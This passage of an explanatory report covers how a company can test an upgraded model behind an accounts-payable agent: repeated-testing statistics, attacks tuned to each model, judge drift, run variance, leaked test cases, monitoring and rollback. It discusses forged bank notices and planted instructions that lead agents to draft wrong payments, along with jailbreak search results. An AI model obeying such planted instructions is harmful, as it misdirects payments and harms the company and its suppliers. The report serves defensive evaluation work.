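If the new model fails, the team will probably adjust the instructions and try again. If it keeps retesting on the same cases, a version will eventually pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models that were all slightly too harmful. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary test let a harmful one through 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A simpler precaution is to adjust the agent on one set of cases and save another for a single final test.

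Small losses also add up across upgrades. Five releases that are each 1 point worse than the one before can all pass and leave the agent 5 points worse. Comparing every candidate with a fixed early version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total loss.

### Errors that distort the comparison

**Attacks tuned only to the old model.** Reusing attacks developed against the old model makes almost any replacement look safer. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used software to search for attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 12.3% for attacks developed against Gemma 4 itself. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, and the attacks were jailbreaks, so the size of the gap may differ for planted documents. *AgentCanary* (2026)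 also found that a fixed set of attacks is an incomplete test, because attacks refined using the agent's own responses were harder for most models to resist. A fair comparison uses equal numbers of attacks tuned to each model, developed with equal effort, and runs all of them on both models.

**The judge may change too.** If one version of a judge model scores the old agent and another scores the new one, a difference in scores may come from the judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, four of five judge updates clearly changed how closely the judge agreed with human scores, but in no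 consistent direction.

The company should save both agents' outputs and score them with the same judge. If it has to replace the judge, Zhang and Yang suggest testing the new one with about 200 calls on cases of known quality. If the scores shift uniformly, the company only needs to recalibrate. If the order of the cases has changed, it has to score them all again, and if nearly every case gets the same score, it shouldn't use the new judge. For payments it can often do without a judge, because ordinary software can compare the drafted account number with the right one.

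**Single runs.** For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and setting the models' randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that repeating the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, more than the differences between configurations. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that McNemar's test doesn't allow for variation between repeated runs because it treats each outcome as fixed.

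The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference between the models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting the upgrade it studied takes about 21 runs of each model. As in memory tests, repeated runs of the same task don't count as extra cases. *Stateful CARS* (2026) has 90 paired runs of an agent but only 15 different tasks, which is too few to establish non-inferiority even with a margin of 10 points.

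The company can average the runs for each case and compare the models case by case. For attacks, it may be better to count a case as failed if any run fails, since an attacker can try again. A model that fails a case 10% of the time will fail at least one of five runs 41% of the time.

**Test cases that have leaked into training.** A newer model usually has more recent training data, which may include published test cases and discussions of the answers. It can then pass cases because it has already learned the answers, which makes the upgrade look better than it is. The company should write its own cases, keep them private, and check whether the new model's lead shrinks on them. Tuning an agent on its test data has a similar effect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents' gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on.

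### When to retest

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026), a proposal for financial institutions, would suspend an agent as soon as its underlying model changes. It sorts agents into three tiers by risk. Before a top-tier agent can return to work, the institution must run attack tests and collect at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning, and people must check at least a tenth of them. The middle tier needs 200 samples, and neither tier can get a waiver.

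This policy makes it hard for an untested model to stay in use, but it takes a lot of engineering time. In the VentureBeat survey that Marshall reports, 36% of respondents whose companies had swapped a model said it took more than a month of extra engineering, and a new leading model arrives every few months. A failed agent also blocks every agent that depends on it. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others. The simulation used synthetic data and no real language model, so it shows how the blocking rule works but doesn't test whether revalidation catches unsafe models.

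The suspension also depends on detecting the change. The proposal has software check the model's version with the provider, hourly for the top tier, but this would miss a change made under the same name. A company that has pinned the old version can keep using it while testing the new one, so suspension makes sense only when the model has already changed.

A less laborious policy is to test in proportion to risk, with a full comparison for an agent that drafts payments and a short one for an agent that summarises meetings. In April 2026, US bank regulators set out a risk-based approach to models in *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions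 unanswered*. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves how it might apply to agents.

Testing by risk saves money only if the company correctly predicts where harm will occur. The size of the upgrade is a poor guide to this, and what the agent can do is a better basis for deciding how much to test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* warns against reusing an assessment after even a small upgrade. The point release it found easier to attack than Fable 5 also had different weak points. Mistral Small 3.2, the judge that gave nearly every proposal the same score, was also a minor update.

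Continuous sampling of live traffic can catch unannounced changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor in which a cheap model scores every response and a stronger judge scores a sample. The judge also regularly rescores a fixed set of examples that people have marked, so any change in those scores must come from the judge. The system costs about 64% as much as using the stronger judge on everything, or 21% in a setting that misses more.

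If sampled results are checked repeatedly, the statistical test has to account for that. Li followed the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after each new result and got false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Averaging across topics can also hide a problem in one of them. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic, while one that tracked topics separately did.

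For the accounts-payable assistant, the main drawback of sampling is that it finds problems only after they reach real work. Even with the stronger judge scoring every response, Li's monitor typically needed 327 responses to detect a decline. Live traffic also contains few forged bank notices, and might contain none for months. The company can add its own test forgeries if it ensures that nobody can release the resulting payments. A full comparison before each planned switch, with sampling for unannounced changes, would suit this agent better than either policy alone.

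### The case against delay

Testing keeps the old model in use longer, and the old model also makes mistakes. *ToolHazard* (2026), a test of planted instructions, found that newer and more capable generations generally resisted attacks better, though not by much. Some upgrades, such as the move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, bring larger gains. Suppose the company receives 50 forged notices a month, and the old model drafts a wrong payment for 4% of them while the new one does so for 1%. Each month of delay then adds 1.5 wrong drafts on average.

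A non-inferiority test compares the new model only with the old one, so it doesn't count the harm the old model may do while the upgrade is delayed. Going back to the old model guarantees that safety gets no worse, but it doesn't show that the old model is safe enough. If the old model exceeds the company's limit on wrong payments, the company should restrict the agent while testing continues, for example by stopping it from drafting payments to changed accounts. The company can also shorten the delay by testing payments first and travel expenses later.

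### Release and rollback

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a release plan by Ponduru. The new version first replays recorded work, then runs in a sandbox, and then handles a small share of real traffic in a canary release. An independent review comes before the wider release, and the plan includes criteria for returning to the previous version.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours. That advice concerns changes to prompts, and the period is too short for this agent. If the assistant drafts 200 payments a day, 5% of two days' work is 20 drafts. Even if all 20 were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Probably none of the 20 would involve a changed bank account. A small release limits the damage from a bad model and exposes obvious faults, but it can't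 replace the attack tests. The company should continue the small release until several suppliers have changed banks.

A trial of the new model should divide the work between the old and new models by supplier and give each model its own copy of the memory. If the work were divided by request, the old model could read notes that the new one had written, and a bad note would affect payments outside the trial.

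Before the release, the company should choose the conditions for returning to the old model, such as any draft to an unconfirmed account. Software can apply some of these conditions automatically. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that approved 36 of 38 test runs and rejected the first two because too few answers had supporting evidence. Those tests took place before release and measured general quality, so they don't show how well such a gate would stop an attack.

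Switching back to the old model doesn't remove what the new one saved to memory. The company should copy the memory before the release, and the software should label each entry added during the release with the model that wrote it. After a rollback, someone can check or remove the new model's entries and review any payments that relied on them. The old model also has to be available, and a provider can withdraw even a pinned version. If that happens, the company can use a second model from another provider, provided it has already passed the same tests.
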